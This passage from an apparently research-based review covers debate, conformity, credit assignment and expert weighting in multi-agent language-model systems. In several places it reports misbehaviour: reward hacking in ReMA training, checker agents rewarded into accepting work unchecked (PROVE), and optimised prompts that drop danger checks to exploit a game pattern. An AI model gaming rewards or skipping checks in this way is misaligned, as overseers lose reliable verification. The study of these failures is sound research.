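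Another team of agents in the same study shows that an agent can be useful while doing little of the reasoning. A generator wrote solutions and an evaluator decided whether to send them back. With separately trained agents of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single trained model. The evaluator had mainly learned to return unfinished answers, and at the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule for returning them worked about as well. Zeng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

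How an algorithm scales rewards can also matter when agents don't share weights. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compared each agent's results with that agent's own average and spread instead of the whole team's. On a search task with Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 28.0% to 43.8%.

A more direct way to assign credit is to rerun the team. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does this by returning to the point where an agent wrote a message, replacing it with an alternative and letting the team finish. The difference in outcome measures the original message's value. This requires extra runs, but it measures contribution to the result rather than influence on the next message.

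### When checking a partner does not pay

Rewards can teach an agent that checks another's work to stop checking. According to *PROVE* (2026), rewarding a checker for correct verdicts favours accepting a partner's work without evidence whenever that work is right more than half the time. If the work is right with probability p, accepting it blindly gives a correct verdict with probability p, and rejecting it blindly does so with probability 1 − p.

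In the paper's experiments, the base model solved 86–87% of its tasks. A checker that refused to accept work without evidence would therefore be scored as wrong in most cases. An extra penalty for accepting incorrect work can fix this only if its size suits the probability that the work is correct, which varies between tasks and changes as the agents learn.

If one agent does all the work, its view could also come to dominate. When a reviewer has learned to accept whatever it receives, the agent that writes the proposal makes the decision. This is an inference, because the result is about what the reward favours and includes no measure of who controls a team's decisions.

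In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested what happens when agents must pay to check for danger. In a text-based game, each agent chooses from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, and to do so the partner must pay a fee and give up the chance of a smaller reward of its own. In a version with a scripted partner, the agent gains from checking only if its share of the team's reward is above 0.35 + k, where k is the fee. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that receives less than 45% of the team's reward earns more by not checking, although the team does worse.

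OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking was against its own interest. Both models understood the payoffs, so the incentive alone did not determine their behaviour. The models received no training in the game, so the experiment shows how they respond to stated rewards, not what training on those rewards would produce.

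Malenfant then had an optimiser rewrite the agents' prompts to raise the overall score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts exploited the fact that the unsafe option in the game always looked the most valuable. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% under one alternative and to zero under another.

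### Rewards for agreement and approval

When no correct answer is available for training, a developer can reward agreement instead. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) holds a debate, takes the majority's final answer and trains the agents to prefer responses that match it. If the triage agent in the medical panel persuades the gastroenterology agent of "reflux", the training treats the cardiology agent's answer of "heart" as a bad example, even if it is right. This could teach agents to give in to a majority or to one persuasive agent, but testing that would require measuring each agent's influence before and after training.

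*Learning to Deliberate* (2025) rewards agents for correcting their own answers and for improving the group's decision. It calculates the group reward by comparing the decision with and without an agent's input. The agent earns +1 if its input turns a wrong decision into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. A lone dissenter who is right therefore earns the group reward only by changing the outcome. When all three members of a panel independently reach the right answer, each earns a group reward of 0 because the other two would have been enough.

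Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix laziness in ReMA by rewarding agents with scores from a separate model that judged every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, meaning the agents learned to raise their scores without doing better work. The formula they give adds the judge's score to a term that tracks how much the model has changed, rather than to the reward, as one would expect, so this may not be a fair test of such judges.

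The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared rewards among the field's recurring failures. It also warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift with them until its scores are uninformative. As one alternative, it describes CriticLean, which trains a critic on the results of Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically.

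## Is agreement due to one agent, the majority or a shared model?

Suppose the triage agent in the medical panel opens with "reflux", the cardiology and gastroenterology agents open with "heart", and all three agree after a debate. Several explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

- If one agent has captured the panel, the others move to that agent's answer even when it starts alone.
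- Under majority pressure, the larger side wins, so the panel ends at "heart", whichever agent is the odd one out.
- If the agents share a base model, they tend to agree from the start, and they may drift back to their common answer after a chance disagreement.
- Agents may also converge because the system asks them to answer again. In that case they would agree even if no messages passed between them.

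Capture and majority pressure both work through messages between agents, so neither can explain agreement that also forms in a reflection control, where the agents don't see one another's answers.

### Two against one

Batra and colleagues ran debates between three copies of one model. When the opening answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the majority's opening answer in 76% of cases with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma.

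Capture by one agent would produce figures similar to these, even though they suggest majority pressure. In a two-to-one split, if each agent's opening answer is equally likely to be in the majority, any one agent has a two-thirds chance of being there. If one such agent always decided the outcome, the group would end at the majority's answer 67% of the time. Under pure majority pressure, it would do so 100% of the time. All three observed figures are at least as close to 67% as to 100%, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 67% to 80%.

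Reconsideration would also favour the majority, because a model is likely to return to the answer most of its copies gave at first. On these split questions, debate produced unanimity only 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection. The final answers alone are therefore not enough to identify the cause.

Experiments that control how many agents hold each view give clearer evidence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer against three wrong ones raised accuracy only a little compared with adding a second.

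*LLMs Trust Their Own* found a similar threshold in small and medium-sized models. Each agent faced seven peers, of whom a varying number were allies who opposed the wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters gave in to the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no ally and 25.2% with two, but only 3.5% with four, when the allies outnumbered the other peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in less often with even one ally, and their rate fell from 7.1% with none to 0.3% with four. Larger models may therefore depend less on which side has the majority.

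### Agreement without persuasion

Hao and colleagues also measured how often agents change their answers without peer influence. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. It saw either nothing from its peers, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one per agent per question.

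When agents reflected without any peer information, they changed their answers in 37% of cases. In the 3,277 cases where an agent kept its answer on reflection, it adopted a peer's answer 29% of the time after seeing only the peers' answers. In another 487 cases, it switched to a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes made after agents saw their peers' answers, 55% came from agents that also changed their answers without peer information, though not always to the same answer. Counting every change during a debate as peer influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

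How often an agent changes its answers on its own depends on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers after reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7% of answers, while a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8%. A reflection control is therefore fair only if its wording matches that of the debate prompt.

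Adopting a peer's answer helped about as often as it hurt. Of the 960 times agents adopted an answer after seeing only the answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was 77.35% accurate after either full debate or reflection, but debate used 57% more tokens.

Agents can converge without persuasion even when they run on different models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether short computer programs were correct. The models first voted independently, then went through three debate rounds in which they read anonymised verdicts and excerpts of reasoning. Among the 291 programs with usable replies in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three. Accuracy rose only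 from 91.8% to 92.4%.

Shu then repeated the first debate round with parts of the messages missing. The table compares the results on 280 programs with usable replies in every condition.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first vote) | 43.2 |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2 |
| No verdicts, only a request for a second look | 83.6 |
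| Peers' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 |

Having judges look again without any peer information accounted for 80% of the rise in agreement. Showing them their peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts added only four percentage points to the effect of the verdicts alone. A single shared base model can't explain this agreement. Judges may have dropped mistaken objections when they looked again, since most of the programs were correct.

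In the main debate, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. Shu reports that 89.5% did so even when the verdicts shown were random, and concludes that judges follow whatever majority they see. But the random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time, so the majority among the six shown would be "correct" in about 99% of cases without a tie. A general drift towards "correct" could therefore produce much of the 89.5%.

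The debate results also come from relatively easy programs, because Shu dropped a program whenever a judge's reply was unreadable. Of the programs dropped in the first debate round, 31% had opening votes of four to three, compared with 4% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable replies came from one judge, and unanimity rose just as sharply without that judge, from 55% to 95%.

Something similar happens in open-ended conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

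When a single agent continued from its own earlier text, the meaning of what it wrote also shifted early and then changed more slowly. This narrowing may therefore not require interaction between agents. Kong and colleagues suggest that it happens because a model keeps building on the ideas that already dominate its text. Their study measured how much the text varied in meaning, so it can't show whether a group would agree on a decision.

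### How many independent opinions remain?

Batra and colleagues measured how much of a majority vote's ability to correct errors remains after three agents debate. They calculated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to.

Score each agent 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let v be the variance of one agent's score and r the correlation between any two agents' scores. The variance of the three agents' average score is

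(3v + 6rv)/9 = v(1 + 2r)/3,

because the sum of the scores contributes three variances of v and six covariance terms of rv. The average score of n independent agents has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = 3/(1 + 2r).

The three agents count as three voters if their correctness is unrelated (r = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (r = 1). With r = 0.5, n = 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so the second and third agents together add only half an independent voter.

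On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection.

Counting only questions with opening disagreement makes the agents look more independent, because it leaves out every question on which they agreed from the start. On all questions with a reference answer, three agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after three rounds of debate. After three rounds of reflection, in which copies of one model never communicated, they were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62, so they were not independent even without debate. The shared model probably explains part of this, but correctness would also be correlated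 among unrelated models, because some questions are easy for all of them and others are hard.

Debate also made all three agents more likely to give the same wrong answer than reflection did. The increase was 3.1 percentage points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama (from 11.8% of questions with reflection to 19.2% with debate). However, on Qwen and Gemma, the majority was 1.2 points more accurate after debate than in a vote on the opening answers. The 0.5-point gain on Llama may be due to chance.

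Some of this wrong agreement arises even without messages between agents. When the opening majority was wrong, all three agents ended on that majority's answer after debate 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, which involves no messages between agents, they did so 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama.

The number of independent voters measures how much agents' correctness depends on one another, but not what causes that dependence. It would fall to one if a single agent dictated every answer, if two agents always overruled the third, or if all three made the same mistakes because they shared a model.

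### Can a few agents still hold most of the influence?

Bause and colleagues found that influence was concentrated in a small subset of agents, whereas Batra and colleagues' groups usually settled on the answer the majority had started with. Different measurements may explain much of this apparent conflict. Bause and colleagues estimated how much each agent's opening belief influenced the others, while Batra and colleagues recorded which opening answer the group adopted. A dominant agent is often in the majority. In a group of five that splits three to two, any given agent has a 60% chance of being in the majority, and in a four-to-one split, 80%. The chance may be even higher for a confident agent, since confidence and correctness tended to go together in Bause and colleagues' discussions.

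Roles may also matter, because the contrasting prompts in most of Bause and colleagues' discussions could make some agents more confident than others. Batra and colleagues' agents were identical copies without roles, so any difference in confidence came from chance and would not favor the same agent on every question.

Group size could also contribute. In a group of three, a lone agent facing a majority always faces two agents who agree, whereas in a group of five the other four may be divided among several answers. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own discussions, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

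Differences between models don't create a fixed order of influence either. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tracked which models deferred to which over several turns, on questions with and without correct answers. Groups of identical models showed no consistent hierarchy, and mixed groups developed one only under specific conditions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred more often when the researchers rotated the answers. A model's identity may be only part of the reason others follow it.

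In some pairs of models, the same model usually defers to the other. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 74–78% of disagreements, whether its prompt gave it high or low status. The paper suggests that when a model disagrees with a more capable one, the disagreement is good evidence that the less capable model is wrong, which would make this deference reasonable. Assigning high status to GPT-4.1-nano did make it less willing to defer.

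### How a group can agree without a leader

A group can also become unanimous when all its agents are equally influential. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which many small parts align with their neighbours. Each agent chooses between two options, counted as +1 and −1, and m is the average choice. In simplified form, the average changes from one round to the next as

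m(t+1) = tanh[(λz m(t) + h)/T].

Here λ is how strongly each agent conforms, z is how many peers it reads, and h is the preference all agents share. T is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes a model's choices more random. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

A slight preference grows into a near-consensus once λz/T exceeds about 1. For example, if h/T is 0.05 and λz/T is 0.5, the average settles at about 0.10, so 55% of agents choose the favoured option. With λz/T at 2 and the same h/T, the average settles at about 0.96, and 98% choose it. In small groups, chance makes this change more gradual.

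Okawa tested the prediction on tasks that included recommending investments. At low temperatures, groups of ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents took one or two rounds to reach a consensus that favoured US stocks. Higher temperatures weakened this bias.

However, low temperature can produce agreement without conformity. If λ is zero, the formula becomes m = tanh(h/T), which still approaches full agreement as T falls, because copies of a model make the same choice when there is almost no randomness. When Okawa fitted the formula to a task about gender bias, conformity was negative for the GPT models and strongly positive for DeepSeek. If those estimates are right, the GPT agents agreed on that task because they shared a preference rather than because they followed one another.

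A shared preference doesn't always predict what a group will choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. An agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and it remembered its last five meetings. All the agents in a population were copies of one model. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups.

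In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. For instance, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Identical agents may therefore agree unanimously on a view that none of them would favour alone.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability that they settled on "African" was 60% in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. A few early choices can decide the result in a small group, so one agent's choice may be decisive by luck, but a single choice hardly matters in a large group of this kind. Flint and colleagues didn't include unusually stubborn agents or an orchestrator, either of which could keep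 one agent influential as the group grows.

### Reducing conformity

Answers are best checked before debate, while disagreement between agents still shows which ones may be wrong. In Shu's study, the judges' opening votes gave 24 wrong decisions, 16 of them split. After three rounds of debate, 22 decisions were wrong, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. A system that sends split votes to a human reviewer would have flagged two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

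Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its test cases. Before debate, this improved the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, involving only two programs, and changed no other decisions. After one debate round, it changed none. The direct benefit was small. Because most of the disagreement disappeared even when judges took a second look without peers, a designer should run the check on the first votes, which can be stored if the agents go on to debate.

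Voting without discussion can suit small models better than requiring consensus. *L-MAD* (2026) compared the two for legal reasoning and found that voting did much better with models of about 8 billion parameters, while consensus generally did better with models of about 30 billion or more. Sela found that when 8-billion-parameter agents read opposing arguments, they either kept their position or gave it up completely. Sela kept agents apart while they evaluated the options. This prevents one agent from capturing the others' answers, but also prevents the agents from correcting one another.

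Telling agents to think independently has the same drawback. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt encouraging independence. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers then used the correct answers to select agents that were right but at high risk of being misled. Giving these agents the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. A deployed system would need an independent way to check answers to select agents this way.

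Mixing base models can reduce shared errors, but the evidence that it reduces conformity is uneven. In Okawa's groups of three, combining GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek weakened biased consensus. The average choice ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 as the bias varied, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for groups that used a single model. Shu's seven judges from different providers still became almost unanimous after one round. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), cited by Shu, found that correlated errors leave panels of language models with far fewer effective votes than members. In Kong and colleagues' open-ended conversations, mixing model families did not reliably widen the range of meanings.

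A mixed group may also be easier for one agent to capture. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed models of different sizes, the strongest model won most often, and GPT-3.5-turbo usually gave way to GPT-4.1-nano. Using models of similar ability from different families would reduce this risk.

Raising the sampling temperature is less promising as a general remedy. It weakened biased consensus in Okawa's experiments, and mixing agents with slightly different temperatures improved decisions. However, when Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but the range of meanings within a conversation shrank.

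### Telling the explanations apart

For each explanation, the table lists what to expect if it alone applies. Several usually apply in real groups, so evidence that one contributes doesn't rule out the others.

| Observation | One agent prevails | Majority prevails | Shared model | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | Differ | Differ | Mostly agree | Differ |
| Revision without peer messages | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains | Agreement is already there | Agreement forms |
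| Dominant agent starts alone | Others join it | It joins the others | Rarely happens | Messages make no difference |
| Another agent holds the lone view | Outcome changes | Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same |
| More agents oppose the lone view | Little effect | Lone agent gives way more often | Little effect | Little effect |

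## When should one agent prevail?

Suppose the chest-pain patient has had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and only the cardiology agent can read it. If the panel weights all three agents equally, the other two agents' guesses dilute the one informed opinion. The panel should follow the cardiology agent, but to do so it needs a way to identify which agent is informed.

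### What equal weights cost

Bause and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each question has d possible answers and one agent is the expert on it. The expert gives the right answer a high probability p and divides the rest equally among the wrong answers. The other agents know nothing, so they give every answer the same probability, u = 1/d.

They score beliefs with the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If an agent gives the right answer probability q and spreads the rest evenly, its loss is

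B(q) = (1 − q)² + (d − 1) × [(1 − q)/(d − 1)]² = d/(d − 1) × (1 − q)².

With three agents, four options, p = 0.9 and u = 0.25, the losses are:

- Expert alone: 4/3 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0133
- Equal average, which gives the right answer (0.9 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.467: 4/3 × 0.533² ≈ 0.3793
- One non-expert alone: 4/3 × 0.75² = 0.75

Now suppose the system follows a single agent and picks a non-expert with probability δ. Its expected loss is (1 − δ) × 0.0133 + δ × 0.75, which is below the equal average's loss when

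δ < (0.3793 − 0.0133)/(0.75 − 0.0133) ≈ 0.497.

Following one agent therefore beats equal averaging as long as the system follows the wrong agent less than about 49.7% of the time.

This result supports following different agents on different questions. If each agent is the expert on a third of the questions, a system that always follows the same one follows a non-expert two-thirds of the time. Its loss is 0.504, higher than that of equal averaging. An agent would have to be the expert on just over half of all questions to justify permanent dominance.

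The threshold also depends on the Brier loss, which penalises a right answer given without full confidence. If the system only has to name an answer, equal averaging always picks the right one in this example, because the right answer gets 0.467 and each wrong one gets 0.178. Following one agent then cannot do better.

That changes if the other agents are misled instead of ignorant. Suppose both give 0.7 to the same wrong answer and 0.1 to each of the other three options. The average now gives 0.48 to the wrong answer and 0.37 to the right one, so averaging picks the wrong answer every time, while a system that follows one agent is right whenever it picks the expert. The Brier threshold changes only slightly, to about 48%.

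### When a group beats its best member

A real discussion usually falls somewhere between following one agent and averaging them all. Bause and colleagues give a condition for when such a group has a lower loss than its best single member. Let sⱼ be agent j's opening belief and πⱼ its influence weight on a question, so that the group's final belief is s̄ = Σⱼ πⱼsⱼ. Let rⱼ be agent j's expected Brier loss given everyone's opening beliefs, and let j* be the agent with the lowest loss overall. E means the average over all questions. The condition has three parts:

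- **Specialisation gain**, E[rⱼ* − minⱼ rⱼ], is how much the best all-round agent loses compared with the best agent for each question. It is zero if one agent is best at everything.
- **Local diversity**, E[Σⱼ πⱼ‖sⱼ − s̄‖²], is how widely the opening beliefs are spread around the group's final belief. Spread helps because errors in different directions partly cancel.
- **Routing regret**, E[Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ − minⱼ rⱼ], is the cost of giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question.

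The group beats its best member if

specialisation gain + local diversity > routing regret.

The loss of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the agents' losses minus their diversity. The weighted average beats the best member when this loss is less than the best member's loss. Subtracting the loss of the best agent for each question from both sides of that inequality gives the condition.

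In the example with three equally common specialities, the best all-round agent has a loss of 0.504 and the right expert has a loss of 0.013, so the specialisation gain is 0.491. With equal weights, the group has a diversity of 0.125 and a regret of 0.491. The specialisation gain and diversity add up to 0.616, which is more than the regret, so the group does better than the best all-round agent. If one agent were the expert on every question, the specialisation gain would be zero while diversity and regret stayed the same, so the group would do worse than that agent.

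By a second theorem, a discussion beats a fixed average if giving more weight to competent agents reduces error by more than the loss of diversity increases it.

Both conditions restate that the group's loss is lower, so they can be used to explain a group's success but not to predict it without an answer key. In practice, discussion had little benefit. Five GPT-5.4 Mini agents without special roles scored 82.6% on MMLU-Pro after discussion, versus 80.4% for the average of their opening beliefs, and the margins of error overlap. Both methods scored 91.6% on BBQ, and discussion was slightly worse on CommonsenseQA.

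### Teams that dilute their expert

Groups can also give a competent agent too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents three exercises from research on human groups. Two involved ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea, and the third involved ranking four candidates for student president. Each agent first answered alone. The team then talked for four rounds in random speaking order, and a majority vote on the agents' final answers determined the team's answer.

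One agent, the expert, received all the information needed for a good ranking. In some runs, the researchers told the team who the expert was and instructed the agents to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. In a control, all four agents received the expert's information. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The table shows the total ranking error, where lower is better.

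| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts did about as well together as one did alone, so discussion did not cause the errors. Teams with one expert did much worse, and telling them who the expert was produced a clear improvement only with the student candidates. On the Moon task, an automatically optimised prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test.

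The transcripts suggest that compromise held teams back. On the Moon and student tasks, teams fell further behind their expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and came closer when non-experts deferred more. The sea task showed no clear link. These correlations don't establish cause, because a team that disagrees more for some other reason will also propose more compromises. The gap between team and expert also widened as teams grew from two to eight agents.

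The same habit protected teams from sabotage. One member who had the worst possible ranking and was told to do harm barely affected the result. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single stubborn agent often won others over to a wrong answer. The difference may be because agents can compromise on a ranking but have to choose one answer to a multiple-choice question.

Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best agent named" means the researchers told the team which member was best on that question, and "perfect choice" is the score from picking a member with the right answer whenever there is one.

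| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team, best agent named | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The paper reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect choice, a baseline that requires the answer key and counts lucky guesses. Teams trailed their best single member by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks, but by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

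The paper concludes that teams' main difficulty is using expertise, not finding it. The ranking tasks support this, but the benchmark results are less clear. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams which agent was best closed more than half of the gap to a perfect choice. The researchers identified that agent using the answer key, which a deployed team would not have.

### Does confidence identify the expert?

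Without an answer key, agents need another way to judge who is competent. In Bause and colleagues' discussions, the most influential agents tended to be confident, and confident agents were more often right. If confidence were unrelated to expertise, the most confident of three agents would be a non-expert two-thirds of the time, well above the 49.7% threshold.

Small models' stated confidence is a very weak guide to whether their answers are correct. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten identical agents answer hard mathematics and science questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before any discussion, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 across the models, and 79% to 96% of the ratings were exactly 100.

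Debate made the agents' confidence ratings even less useful. On all three models and both sets of questions, the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents was smaller after debate than in a reflection control. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the difference was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after reflection. In the worst case, debating Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98 on mathematics questions but were right 14% of the time.

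The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Bause and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities an agent gave to every answer, while Bertalanič and Fortuna asked each agent for one number, and most gave the maximum. GPT-5.4 Mini's confidence may also match its accuracy more closely than these small models' confidence does.

Arguing for a side can inflate confidence too. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had pairs of models argue opposite sides and estimate their own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% at the start and 83.3% by the closing round.

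Developers can calibrate agents' confidence scores so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), a debate between GPT-4o mini and a Phi model on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, reached 83.5% accuracy with calibrated scores and 80.1% with raw ones. But another calibration method often gave GPT-4o mini much lower confidence than Phi even when GPT-4o mini was right.

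*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead trains agents to report their confidence accurately, using a logarithmic reward. In its basic form, an agent that states confidence c receives a reward of log c if it is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets its highest average reward by stating 0.7, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. The paper also trains agents to use one another's stated confidence, since accurate reports are useless if the other agents ignore them.

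### Questions without a correct answer

An agent's confidence can't justify its dominance on a question of values, because without agreed correct answers it can't be right more often than the others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models gave verdicts simultaneously, read each other's explanations and could revise their verdicts for up to four rounds.

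GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in 0.6% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. About 290 of these debates began in disagreement and ended in agreement. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most six of them, so at least 98% ended on GPT-4.1's opening verdict. In its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was at least 87%.

GPT-4.1 seems to have dominated without any competence that could justify it, and its dominance affected the kind of verdict the pair reached. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person telling the story 85% of the time, while Gemini did so 51% of the time. GPT-4.1 also appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while its partners appealed more often to empathetic dialogue. However, GPT-4.1's dominance depended on the format. When the models answered in turn, both GPT-4.1 and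 Gemini readily followed earlier verdicts, and Claude did so less.

A system meant to represent several views fails at that purpose if one view wins nearly every time. Pappu and colleagues note that compromise can work well in negotiations over values, although it wastes an expert's knowledge on factual questions. A system could also report the disagreement and let a person choose.

Discussion may change agents' views even when no single agent dominates. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared how models judged moral dilemmas when alone and when in groups of two or three. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater overall benefit.

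Many decisions depend on both facts and values. A cardiology agent may give the best estimate of a patient's chance of surviving an operation, but this doesn't qualify it to decide whether the chance of a longer life is worth the risk. A designer can pose these as separate questions and let the expert agent prevail only on the first.

### Comparing how often an agent prevails with how often it is right

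A practical test uses questions where an agent's opening answer differs from the answer the other agents would have chosen by vote. The agent prevails if the final decision matches its opening answer. For each type of task, evaluators can count how often the agent prevails and how often it is right.

Suppose the cardiology agent disagrees with the rest of a larger panel on 100 heart cases and 100 digestive cases:

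| Cases | Agent right | Others' vote right | Agent prevails | Prevails when right | Prevails when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 80 | 15 | 85 | 72 of 80 | 13 of 20 |
| Digestive | 30 | 60 | 85 | 27 of 30 | 58 of 70 |

The agent prevails about as often as it is right on heart cases, but almost three times as often as it is right on digestive cases, where it usually prevails over a better answer. Combining the two types would hide this difference, because the agent would appear to be right in 55% of cases and the other agents' vote in only 37.5%.

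It isn't always a fault for an agent to prevail more often than it is right. If nobody can tell which heart cases the agent gets wrong, the panel does best by following it in all 100, because the others' vote is right in only 15. The agent's accuracy must therefore be compared with that of the others' vote. The last two columns matter because an agent could be right in 60 cases and prevail in 60, yet prevail mostly when it is wrong. Low figures in the "prevails when right" column would reveal the dilution that Pappu and colleagues found.

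*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* uses a related measure, the share of disagreements in which the correct agent has the higher confidence score. This does not measure whether the group adopts the correct agent's answer.

The test needs known answers and enough disagreements. With 100 cases, a 30% rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The test also doesn't prove that the agent caused the decisions it agreed with.

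For value questions, a designer can compare how often each view prevails with its intended share of influence, instead of with how often it is right. If two models are meant to have equal influence, each should win about half of the disagreements they resolve. GPT-4.1 won at least 98% of the disagreements it resolved with Gemini.

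## How can you test which agent drove a decision?

Assigning each agent a score for its effect on a result is called attribution. An evaluator usually changes something about an agent, reruns the system and compares the results. Lu and colleagues show that the score depends on three choices:

- **The outcome.** This could be the success rate, the computing cost or the answer that wins.
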